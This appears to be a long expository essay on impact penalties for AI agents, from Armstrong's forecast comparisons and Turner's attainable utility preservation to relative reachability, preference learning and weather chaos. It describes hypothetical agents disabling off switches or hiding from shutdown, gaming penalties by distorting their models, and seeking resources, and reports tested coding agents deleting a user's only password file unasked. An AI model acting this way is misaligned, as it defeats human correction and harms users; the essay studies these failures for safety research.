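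Comparing forecasts removes the motive for the weather-control system. The agent would want one only if each later disturbance of the weather added to its penalty, as it does when the penalty is an expected distance between outcomes. When the penalty is based on comparing forecasts, unpredictable disturbances add almost nothing to it. Controlling the weather would add a lot, because it would replace a wide range of possible weather with a narrow one, making the forecasts very different.

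The cancer cure is harder, because the drop in deaths is a predictable result of doing what people asked. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing only worlds in which the task succeeded. Suppose the AI gives stock tips, and a year later its users will announce that the advice was good if it made them rich. The AI compares two sets of worlds in which that announcement is made. In one set it was on, and in the other it was off and a random tip replaced its advice. Its users are rich in both, so it has no reason to make them poor again. If it picks one stock out of a thousand, a random tip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the best one, so the comparison world is unusual but not bizarre.

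In the cancer example, this method would compare a world where the AI provides a cure with one where a cure turns up by luck. Deaths fall in both worlds, so killing people to bring the total back up would now count as an impact. But a random message has almost no chance of describing a cure for cancer. Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, because otherwise the agent would be imitating a very strange world. The method is therefore better suited to picking one option from a list than to inventing something new.

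Another proposal is to split a task between two AIs. In *Reduced impact AI*, a 2013 follow-up to the 2012 post, a comet is heading towards Earth and governments have built a giant laser on the moon. In the 2015 paper the threat is an asteroid, and each of two AIs calculates one coordinate for aiming the laser. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact there. When both AIs are on, the laser hits, and people get a large effect that they chose in advance. The method fails if either AI can find out that the other is running.

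All these schemes rely on the agent's own forecasts. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent could reduce its penalty by changing its model of the world until it believed its impact was small. A very long list of variables would not prevent this, and it might not be enough even if the agent didn't distort its model. One commenter on the 2012 post imagined a group of people writing the constraints and a much more intelligent person looking for a loophole. The commenter guessed that each attempt would take a few days and have about a 1% chance of success, so a loophole would turn up within a year.

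Christiano defended a much more modest proposal than Armstrong's. In Christiano's example, the AI sits in an insulated box, and the penalty covers only the world outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes, its operators destroy everything in the box except the answer, which they read once the hour is over. Yudkowsky asked whether the penalty added anything to the box, the time limit and the destruction of the computer. Christiano called the penalty a formal way of telling the AI to stay in the box. He had joined the argument to show that butterfly effects were not the problem, and he doubted that anyone could define low impact for an AI that did useful work in the world.

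### The breakfast that decides an election

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a low-impact agent may sometimes change history. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on the day of a very close election for a voter whose choices are hard to predict. Partly because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should count as low impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election.

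Their formula also rates the breakfast as low impact if the agent cannot predict the vote. The agent then gives Alice about a 50% chance of winning with either breakfast, so the forecasts are the same. But if the agent knows the voter well enough to be sure that apricots lead to a win for Alice and biscuits to a win for Bob, the forecasts differ completely and R is as large as it can be. The election is just as close as before, and a minor event could still have swung it. So the formula rates the breakfast as low impact because the agent cannot predict the vote, not because the election is close.

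Daniel Filan, who later compiled a list of test cases for impact measures, doubts that the agent should be free to choose the breakfast. In his version, the voter, Charlie, would eat apricots without the AI and vote for Alice. Charlie would prefer biscuits, but would then vote for Bob, and that vote decides the election. Armstrong and Levinstein's reasoning favours serving the biscuits, but Filan is concerned that an agent that can affect many close outcomes could put a lot of pressure on important features of the world. He notes that most impact penalties would lead the agent to serve the apricots.

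Filan also describes a variation that Armstrong suggested to him. The AI can make either a normal breakfast or a "mega-breakfast" better than any other breakfast in existence. Charlie will vote for Norman after the normal breakfast and for Meg after the mega-breakfast. Only this AI can make the mega-breakfast, so it is harder here to say that any minor event could have had the same effect. Filan's instinct is that the AI should make the normal breakfast. He thinks if this is right, the AI should probably serve the apricots in the first case too.

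Filan's worry about many close calls applies even if the agent has very little influence over each one. Suppose it affects 1,000 decisions that would otherwise be 50-50, and raises the chance of the outcome it prefers to 52% in each. Its chance of getting that outcome in most of them rises from about 49% to 89%. If a penalty compared forecasts one decision at a time, the difference would be only 0.02 for each. The agent would detect the bias only if it forecast all 1,000 decisions together and compared that forecast with one for a world in which nobody had turned it on. The difference between the two forecasts would then be at least 0.4.

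## Measuring which goals remain attainable

The penalties described so far all compare one version of the world with another. Alex Turner, who worked on impact penalties as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In Turner's view, an event has a large impact on someone if it greatly changes how well they can achieve their goals. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are running late and hardly at all to anyone else.

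In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Turner argues against measuring impact by changes in the world itself. Losing your keys or failing an important exam changes very few objects but can matter a lot to you. Turner accepts that something physical has to change for an event to matter, but rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change with no effect on anyone's goals.

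Turner also argues that people's sense of impact does not depend on what they think the world is made of. A $20,000 bonus feels just as important to someone who has never heard of molecules. If a penalty worked the same way, an agent that learned more physics would not start treating the normal cooling of a data centre as a huge impact.

One reader of the post illustrated the idea with a pile of money. If the money is fifty steps away, the direction hardly matters. If it is on the Moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri makes no practical difference, because it was already out of reach. This form of coarse-graining treats two states as the same if a person can achieve the same things from either.

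Another reader objected that any useful agent would already ignore the air molecules it displaces, because they do not affect its utility. But an agent may need to model the air for other reasons, such as forecasting the weather, and a penalty on changes to its world state would then count changes to the air.

Turner's account explains why people find events important, but using it directly as a penalty would require the agent to know what people want. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), instead measures the agent's own ability to achieve a range of goals. The hope is that if the agent does not change its own abilities much, it will not change people's abilities much either.

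### The AUP penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start with a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue but uses to measure its impact. Each goal is a reward function, a rule that gives points for what happens. For auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s,a) is the total number of points the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on did whatever was best for that goal. Points that arrive later count for less. This is the attainable utility of goal i after action a. If ∅ is the null action, the penalty is

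R = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s,∅)

This R goes into the same objective as before, U = u − μR. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal, in either direction. The denominator is the agent's total ability if it does nothing. Dividing by this total keeps the penalty the same if the designer scores every goal out of 100 instead of out of 1.

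Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way, and the designer chooses three auxiliary goals: "vase present", "door open" and "battery charged". Going around the vase uses a little charge, while the short route uses a negligible amount.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Walk round the vase | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase present | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Door open | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
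| Battery charged | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| Mean change | 0 | 0.007 | 0.27 |

Whichever route the robot takes, every air molecule in the room ends up somewhere different. This does not affect the penalty, because moving the air makes none of the three goals easier or harder. Dividing by the total of 2.3, as in the formula, gives penalties of about 0.009 for walking round the vase and 0.35 for breaking it. The penalty for breaking it is 40 times as large with or without this division.

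In the earlier box-moving robot example, the short route scored 9 points and the detour 8.8. If we treat each route as a single action with the mean changes in the table, the robot takes the detour at any weight μ between about 0.8 and 1,300.

AUP also avoids saturation by averaging over outcomes before taking a difference. Each Q-value is an average over everything the agent is unsure of, and AUP takes the difference between two Q-values. Naiff and Goel note that the baseline is therefore a fixed list of numbers, even if the baseline state is random. If an ordinary act reshuffles which of ten sites a hurricane hits, the agent's expected success at keeping a particular harbour open stays the same.

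AUP can still give a different result from a comparison of forecasts. Suppose an act predictably moves rain from Tuesday to Wednesday. The forecasts for both days change completely, but an agent that wanted to dry laundry that week could still do it. Now suppose an agent copies the key to a bank vault with no plan to use it. This would barely change a forecast of large-scale variables, but it would greatly change what the agent could do.

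Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. An agent earned 1 point for completing its task and received a hidden penalty of 2 points for causing a side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner. Each auxiliary goal gave every state of the grid a random score between 0 and 1, so none was designed to describe a side effect. The standard setting used 30 such goals, but five were enough to produce careful behaviour. The researchers concluded that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. This makes sense in a small grid, because wedging a crate in a corner makes many states unreachable, and almost any random goal will give high scores to some of them.

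The tests also showed how the weight could be too high. Reaching the target square ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. Finishing therefore changed every Q-value to zero and made R equal to 1. Success earned 1 point, so the agent's total for finishing was 1 − μ. If μ was above 1, this total was negative and the agent never finished.

### Why gains in ability count

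AUP penalizes an agent for becoming more able to achieve its auxiliary goals as well as less able. Turner and colleagues penalize even gains in the ability to do what people want, because people also need to be able to correct the agent. Suppose the agent expects its operators to switch it off unless it hides. Once off, it could achieve nothing, so hiding would increase its attainable utility for every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

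In one of Turner's examples, a robot can stand on any of three squares, and each auxiliary goal is worth 1 if the robot is on a particular square. The robot estimates a 95% chance that a person is about to switch it off, so if it does nothing, its attainable utility for each goal is 0.05. Disabling the off switch would raise this to 1, a change of 0.95, while switching itself off would lower it to 0, a change of 0.05. A penalty on these changes therefore discourages the robot from disabling the switch much more than from switching itself off.

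This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now makes the goal worth 250 points. Waiting one step makes it worth 249, because the value is calculated as if the agent will then do whatever is best for the goal, which includes disabling the switch on the next step. The measured difference is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is 250. The simplest version of AUP, which looks only one step ahead, failed a test of this kind. The solution, as with the vase on the conveyor belt, is to imagine the agent idle for several steps after either choice.

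Counting gains also discourages an agent from acquiring money, computing power or other resources that would help with almost any goal. The agent would incur a penalty as soon as it could use the weather-control system that Arbital imagined, before it had changed any weather. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, counting both gains and losses also helps to avoid giving the agent a motive to preserve particular capabilities.

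### Reachable states and future tasks

Relative reachability, the method Krakovna and colleagues proposed, measures which states the agent can still get to. If the quickest route to a state takes n steps, its reachability is γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent can never get there, its reachability is 0. If n is uncertain, the agent averages γⁿ over the possible values of n. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline, with gains counted as zero.

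Suppose a room contains ten vases, which the agent can break but not mend, and γ is 1, so every state is either reachable or not. Ignoring the agent's position, the agent can initially reach all 1,024 combinations of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking all ten gives 0.999. The older unreachability penalty would be 1 in all three cases.

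Relative reachability therefore distinguishes one broken vase from ten, but each further vase adds less to the penalty. Once five are broken, the sixth adds only 0.016. An AUP penalty with one auxiliary goal per vase would instead add the same amount for each. Relative reachability is roughly AUP with one auxiliary goal for every exact state and only losses counted. Krakovna and colleagues treat the two as members of one family and point out that a designer could also count gains in relative reachability or ignore them in AUP.

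Turner thinks the resemblance is misleading. Relative reachability needs a list of the possible states of the world and a way to decide how much each matters. In the version of AUP that Turner proposed for advanced agents, the goals score the agent's sequence of actions and observations, so the designer does not have to supply such a list.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later gave a reason to care about reachability. They argued that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. For example, an agent that has broken a vase cannot later put flowers in it. Their method gives the agent a bonus for being able to complete a future task, which is to reach a state chosen at random from all possible states.

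On its own, this bonus would again lead the agent to interfere in the sushi restaurant, since a future task might need the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing during the current task. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real agent gets its bonus only when both have finished. If the food would have been gone without the real agent's interference, the reference agent cannot finish a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

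For example, suppose γ is 0.9. If the real agent needs five steps and the reference agent needs three, the bonus is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, instead of 0.9³, or 0.73. The shortfall of 0.14 is the loss that relative reachability would penalize. If the real agent needed only two steps, it would still have to wait for the reference agent, so it would get 0.73 and no reward for its extra ability.

In a deterministic world, the two methods give the same incentives, and the researchers prove that the agent has no motive to interfere. Chaotic systems are deterministic, but an agent that cannot measure them exactly has to treat them as partly random, and the proof does not cover that case. Suppose a future task takes one step in good weather and ten in bad weather, and each kind of weather is equally likely. The bonus formula treats the two agents' weather as independent. If the real agent leaves the weather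 alone, at least one of the two has bad weather three times in four, and the average bonus is 0.49. If it could guarantee itself good weather, the average would rise to 0.62. The agent would then have a reason to control the weather even if its current task had nothing to do with it. AUP would penalize that gain in ability, but relative reachability would not.

The future-tasks method handles delayed harm better than the stepwise-inaction baseline does. Suppose an agent has to go to a shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise-inaction baseline, opening the door incurs a penalty for the expected breakage. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to close the door. The future-tasks method compares the agent with one that never left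 the house and whose vase is still intact, so closing the door increases the bonus.

### Options in a chaotic world

Using exact states brings saturation back. If a state includes the position of every air molecule, then after any act except the null action, the agent can no longer reach any of the states it could have reached otherwise, whether or not it has broken a vase. Relative reachability counts all those states as lost, and the future-tasks bonus is zero because the two agents can never reach the same state.

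A goal such as "vase present" avoids this because a huge number of exact states satisfy it. Walking around the vase replaces one set of reachable states with another, while breaking it makes all the states that satisfy the goal hard to reach.

In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started, Krakovna wrote that nothing can keep earlier states within reach in a chaotic world, but it may still be possible to preserve optionality, meaning the range of things the agent can achieve. She expected chaos to cause no trouble if designers could find a set of goals that was not dominated by irrelevant factors.

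That condition rules out choosing the goals at random, which is the simplest method. In a small grid, random goals concern the positions of a few objects. Krakovna expected that in the real world they would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that could not perceive the molecules would avoid this problem, but it might fail to notice poisonous gas in a room. She suggested choosing goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, and thought this would probably be easier than teaching an AI human values in general.

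Turner was more optimistic about random goals, for two reasons. First, goals defined on the agent's observations would not refer directly to molecules. Second, most goals are easier to achieve with more power and impossible to achieve after a shutdown, so even a random set might be enough to detect large changes in the agent's power. The first reason seems weaker to me, since a random goal could still depend on meaningless details in what a camera records.

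### Rewards and goals

Turner has since rejected an assumption behind much of this work, that a reward function specifies what a trained agent wants. In Turner's later view, reward changes an AI during training by strengthening whatever processes led to the reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may come to care about putting rubbish in bins without caring about reward. Turner added a warning to the original account of AUP, calling its treatment of rewards as goals a misconception.

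This weakens the case that training with an AUP penalty would produce an agent that tries to keep its impact low. The agent might instead learn cautious habits that fail in unfamiliar situations. But the definition of attainable utility does not depend on what any agent wants. Q_i is the number of points the best available course of action would earn under a given rule, and breaking the vase lowers that number. The results in small grids also remain valid, because those agents chose their actions by explicitly calculating or learning these values.

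In 2024 Turner wrote that research on low impact had not yet mattered for the development of advanced AI. Turner thought AUP might one day help train language-model agents to check with their users before doing anything drastic, but added that just asking the agents to check might be enough.

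## The view that impact cannot be defined without human values

Designers have to decide which changes an impact penalty counts. Armstrong and Levinstein's forecasts need a list of variables, and Turner's method needs a set of auxiliary goals. Daniel Filan suspects that making this choice well would take about as much work as teaching an AI human values. Designers who had done that work could drop the penalty.

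### From chaos to human values

Filan made this argument in the online discussion that Turner started about reasons for pessimism. Because of the butterfly effect, a usable penalty has to exclude nearly all the change an agent causes and still count the part that people mind. Filan could not see how to do this without describing the world in nearly the terms people use to judge whether one world is better than another. Learning that description would probably take as much human input as learning values does. An AI that had learned values would not need a separate penalty, because it would already treat a broken vase as bad. Filan called this an impression rather than a belief, and noted that some competent people disagreed.

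An agent that compares forecasts can ignore unpredictable changes without knowing anything about people, so chaos alone does not show that defining impact requires human values. The harder cases are large, predictable changes that nobody cares about.

In 2021 Armstrong, who had helped invent the comparison of forecasts, described such a case, which Naiff and Goel call the orbit imbalance problem. An AI detects that its work has pushed the Earth slightly off balance, and estimates that the planets' orbits will be noticeably different within a billion years. The Earth has about 15 trillion times the mass of all living people. If impact is mass multiplied by distance, moving the Earth by a tenth of a millimetre counts as much as carrying everyone alive 1.5 million kilometres, about four times the distance to the Moon. By this measure, killing everyone would have a trivial impact and would be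 worth doing if it helped the AI correct the orbits.

Describing the world only by its large objects would not help, since planets are very large objects. The argument needs only one predictable change that is physically bigger than a massacre, so it still works if planetary orbits might be too chaotic over such long periods for a real agent to forecast the shift. Diverting a barren asteroid would be enough, because an asteroid a kilometre across has more mass than the whole human population.

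The example shows that physical size is a poor measure of impact, but not that every variable on a designer's list has to be something people value. Armstrong included circus ticket prices, for example, only as a way to detect an agent gaining power. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that people would call the Moon's disappearance a huge impact even if they cared only about the knock-on effects. A variable works as a stand-in if it changes a lot only when something people care about changes too. The positions of air molecules don't work because they change whatever the agent does.

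Armstrong also argued that a powerful AI cannot avoid choosing between large impacts. The example uses Yudkowsky's test task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and doing nothing else. Suppose the AI builds a swarm of tiny robots to copy the strawberry. Afterwards, it has to decide who, if anyone, may use the robots. Any decision could change the world enormously, so the AI needs a way to choose that does not depend on the size of the change.

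A commenter agreed that a safe AI would need some information about human values, but thought this a weak conclusion because the language model GPT-3 already contained a great deal of it. When the stakes are unclear, the AI could explain the options and ask, as a good personal assistant would. It could do this without predicting what people would decide, but it would need to recognize which decisions they would want to make themselves.

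### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. An objective measure does not depend on human values, so an act gets the same penalty whatever people want. A safe measure prevents every catastrophic plan. A useful measure still lets the agent do things worth building it for.

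Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to achieve together. In Shah's example, an agent can earn at most 1 point for its task, and the penalty is 1.01 for anything other than the null action. This penalty is objective and safe, but the agent never does anything. With no penalty, the measure is objective and the agent is useful but unsafe. An agent that fully understood and shared human values would be safe and useful, but its measure of impact would not be objective.

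Getting all three is hard because good and bad acts can have equally large effects. A vaccine that saves a million lives changes a country's population by as much as a poison that kills a million people. A measure based only on the size of the change has to allow both or block both. The problem also arises with small tasks. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a robot that buys a cup of coffee because making one would have an impact on the water and the coffee machine.

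Shah's own test was a request to design a robot that cares for elderly people. Shah doubted that an AUP agent could do this with low impact, and expected that a penalty loose enough to allow it would also allow some other combination of goal and plan that would cause a catastrophe.

Turner, who had then worked on the method for about two months, replied that people had wrongly called earlier problems with impact measures insoluble, and that "I don't see how to do it" is easily mistaken for "it can't be done". Shah accepted that the original wording was too strong, and instead challenged anyone who proposes an impact measure to explain why the argument does not apply to it. Treating the claim as a challenge seems right, because Shah has not proved that the three properties conflict, but the vaccine and the poison are a problem for any measure based only on size.

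A designer could also settle for less safety by trying to prevent only catastrophes. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion Turner started, pointed out that nobody could safely use the resulting agent for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget, because it might still cause any harm short of a catastrophe. It would be worth using only for work that reduced some even greater danger.

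### Learning preferences from the initial state

Krakovna thinks it matters little whether an impact measure is free of human values, as long as it is easier to specify than human values as a whole. Her example was a method that learns what to leave alone from how people have already arranged their surroundings.

AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) explains the idea with a house of cards. Someone who sees one for the first time knows not to knock it down, because someone must have built it and would not have put in so much effort without caring about the result.

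Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. A robot arrives in a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. It sees only the present state, s₀, and asks which preferences would make that state likely. The candidate preferences are lists of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. The probability of the present state is

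p(s₀|θ) = Σ_τ p(τ|θ)

where the sum covers every possible history τ that ends in s₀. To work out how likely each history is, the robot assumes that Alice usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. If one action is worth 3 points more to her than another, she is e³, or about 20, times as likely to choose it. The robot then adjusts θ until s₀ is as probable as possible, and adds the learned weights to the score for its own task.

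Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and half of the shortest routes go through a vase. If she did not care about the vase, it would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. If she did care, it would almost certainly still be there. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares. The room would look much the same whether or not she liked walking on the carpet, so the robot learns little about that preference.

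Shah and colleagues compared the method with two impact penalties in small grid worlds. The table shows whether the robot did what Alice wanted.

| Test | Penalty on change from the starting state | Relative reachability | Learning from the initial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harvest apples without being asked | No | No | Yes |
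| Replace the train's battery without being asked | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot with the penalty on change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery test, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running. The learning robot inferred that Alice was willing to use up batteries to keep the train going, and did the same. Both penalties counted using up batteries as a side effect to avoid.

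The learning robot broke the vase in the last test because Alice had never had a reason to go near it, so the intact vase was no evidence of what she wanted. This seriously limits the method's use for preventing catastrophes, since people have never had to choose whether to cause most of them. Filan pointed out to Shah that an agent using the method might infer that people do not care what the atmosphere is made of, or that they want more carbon dioxide in it. An agent cooling a data centre could similarly learn a lot about people's preferences on furniture and almost nothing about their preferences on ice ages. Shah did not expect the method to prevent catastrophes, and presented it as a way to avoid some bad outcomes without asking people for more feedback.

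The strength of the method's answer to Filan depends on where the features come from. Shah and colleagues wrote them by hand, and also gave the robot a correct model of how its world worked. The features leave out the air molecules, which keeps the penalty from saturating again in a chaotic world. If the weights could attach to any complete world state, the simplest explanation of s₀ would be that Alice wanted exactly s₀, and the penalty would saturate.

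Shah was unsure whether good features are more like facts or more like values. A capable AI might arrive at them just by learning to describe the world efficiently. In that case Krakovna's reply would keep the definition of impact largely independent of human values, because nobody would have to tell the AI what to care about. But the features might seem natural only because people already use them, and then designers would have to supply the human description that Filan had in mind. A follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, uses learned features to extend the method beyond grid worlds.

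### Asking people about impact

Naiff and Goel propose learning directly from people by asking them a narrower question. They use the term "impact value learning" for the part of value learning that an agent needs in order to have low impact. A participant in Turner's discussion had similarly suggested asking people how different two situations are, instead of which is better.

Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful, though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, the agent could use the highest rating that anyone gives. Naiff and Goel also think that errors matter less in learning impact than in learning values. Overrating the impact of an act makes the agent less useful but no more dangerous. The agent doesn't need an exact figure for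 a catastrophe, as long as the figure is high enough to make the agent avoid it.

A penalty can overrate harmless acts and still work, but only up to a point. In the data-centre case, no weight worked once the penalty for normal cooling came too close to the penalty for an ice age. Saturation is an extreme case of this overrating.

If the highest rating is used, a harmless act is more likely to be rated drastic as the number of raters grows. Suppose each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of calling a harmless act drastic. The chance that at least one person does so is 63% among 1,000 people and nearly 100% among 10,000. Some disagreements about impact come from disagreements about value. People who think chickens matter morally will rate the impact of a million chickens dying much higher than people who do not.

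This approach is not objective in Shah's sense, since every rating comes from a person. It is still somewhat neutral between people, because the agent does not have to decide whose idea of a good world is right. Naiff and Goel also suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings once the AI has a good model of the world, so that later learning would be less likely to change what it counts as impact.

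Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, had annotators rate the impact of actions on a phone, such as sending a message or deleting an account. An action had minimal impact if the annotator would let an AI do it unasked, moderate impact if they would want to confirm it, and significant impact if they would insist on doing it themselves. Pairs of annotators gave the same rating 95% of the time. They agreed only 55.5% of the time on how reversible an action was, although that question had five possible answers instead of three. The agreement on impact is encouraging for Naiff and Goel, but the annotators did not judge which actions were good, so the study cannot show that people agree more about impact than about value. The best language model in the study matched people's ratings 58% of the time. Models were often too cautious, and one rated clearing a calculator's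 empty history as a significant impact. Much more capable models have since replaced them.

Other researchers have used human feedback to teach agents about side effects. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does this in four simulated environments, using explicit and implicit feedback. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), however, researchers have mostly studied side effects in agents built on language models by testing finished systems.

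One such test, in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), counts an action as a violation if it changes something or reads sensitive data without the user's explicit or implicit authorization, regardless of the size of the change. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords, a change about the same size as deleting any of the other files.

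The agents committed far fewer violations when their instructions spelled out what they were allowed to do. Removing this part of the instructions raised the violation rate of Anthropic's Claude Code from 0% to 17.1% on matched tasks. Violation rates also depended heavily on the software around the model. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. This supports the commenter who told Armstrong that an AI could ask a person, at least for tasks where someone is available to answer.

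*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests the conflict between safety and usefulness on a small scale. Its language-model agents do favours for one another that can break an absent team's work. Penalizing harmful favours made the agents safer, but partly because they helped less often. When an automatic check instead showed the agents which of their changes had broken something, harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 87%. The check was possible because people had already written tests specifying what the absent team's code was supposed to do.

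## Whether small disturbances wash out in weather and climate

The butterfly-effect objection starts from the factual claim that an act as slight as running a computer eventually changes the weather everywhere. Weather scientists have studied this for more than sixty years. Most of their evidence suggests that small disturbances have lasting effects on the weather but usually not on the climate, meaning the long-run statistics of the weather.

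### A limit that better measurement cannot remove

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, reran a weather program with one of its dozen or so variables rounded from 0.506127 to 0.506. Campbell (2025) reports in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* that the new forecast was dramatically different. In 1963 Lorenz published a much simpler model, with only three equations, that was just as sensitive to small changes.

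In the 1963 model, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like by making the initial error small enough. But in a 1969 paper, Lorenz proposed that two nearly identical states of a fluid with motions of many sizes will, within a fixed time, become as different as two states picked at random, no matter how small the initial difference is. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls this the real butterfly effect.

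It happens because smaller motions change faster. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system 1,000 km across double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds sooner still. Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, gives the example of a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storm systems well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes brings in smaller motions. If their errors grow twice as fast, the forecast improves by only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, so even with infinitely small boxes the total is

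7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The sum is finite only because each term is a fixed fraction of the one before. In the real atmosphere, this depends on how energy is divided among motions of different sizes. If energy falls off as k⁻ᵖ, where k is the number of waves that fit into a given distance, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). A large k means small motions. When p is 5/3, halving the size of the eddies cuts their turnover time to 63% of its previous value, so the times add up to a finite total. When p is 3, eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, so each halving adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, put the change from one value to the other at about 400 km. Below that size p is about 5/3, so the small motions make the total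 finite.

Lorenz's 1969 model is a weak basis for estimating the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. It combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy across scales that does not suit that equation, which *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes as the main objection to the model. The well-known estimate of two weeks is older than the 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid flow have such a limit at all.

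Modern simulations provide better evidence. Selz and Craig used ICON, a physics-based model that the German Weather Service helped to develop. They ran it from five starting points that differed by only 0.1% of forecasters' usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. In the most detailed version, the energy of the wind differences between the runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where rain was falling. After two days the growth had slowed to one doubling a day.

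Energy is proportional to the square of wind speed, so shrinking the initial differences to a thousandth cuts their energy to a millionth, which is about 20 halvings. If that energy had doubled once a day from the beginning, the forecasts would have stayed useful for about 20 more days. The gain in ICON was much smaller. When Selz and Craig tried ten sizes of initial error in coarser versions of the model that needed less computation, the time before the forecasts became useless levelled off at 12 to 13 days as the error shrank.

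Other estimates are somewhat longer, partly because researchers differ on when a forecast becomes useless. Vonich and Hakim list estimates of about 15 days for middle latitudes if forecasters cut today's initial errors tenfold, 17 days in simulations that start from nearly identical states, and more than 20 days for the tropics. For averages over many forecasts, the estimate is about 23 days.

The limit does not depend on the size of the disturbance, which matters far more for impact penalties than whether the limit is 13 days or 23. Acting more gently would delay an agent's effect on the weather by a couple of weeks at most, whereas in the logistic map a small enough nudge takes as long as one likes to grow.

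### AI weather models

Vonich and Hakim think the limit may be much further away. They used GraphCast, an AI forecasting model trained on past weather records, to predict the weather from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they kept adjusting the starting conditions until the forecast matched what had happened, which reduced ten-day errors by 86% on average. In 61 cases they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather, and it kept some skill for 33 days.

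Making these adjustments required already knowing how the weather turned out, so this is not forecasting. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time to use them. When they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement was at most 21%, so many of the adjustments probably made up for GraphCast's own mistakes.

AI models may also not be the right place to look for the limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather with tiny disturbances and found none of the rapid early growth. Taken at face value, this result meant that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Their 2026 study repeated the test on six AI models, including GraphCast, with the same five starting points they had used for ICON.

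None of the six behaved like ICON. Pangu-Weather and a much larger model, Aurora, again showed no rapid growth. The other four showed some, but it looked like noise scattered over the map and was unconnected to rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the growth vanished when Selz and Craig ran the models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. The likely cause was the graphics chip's rounding errors, which were larger than the disturbance being tested. GraphCast's results implied a limit of 15 or 17 days, depending on the processor, but for the wrong physical reasons.

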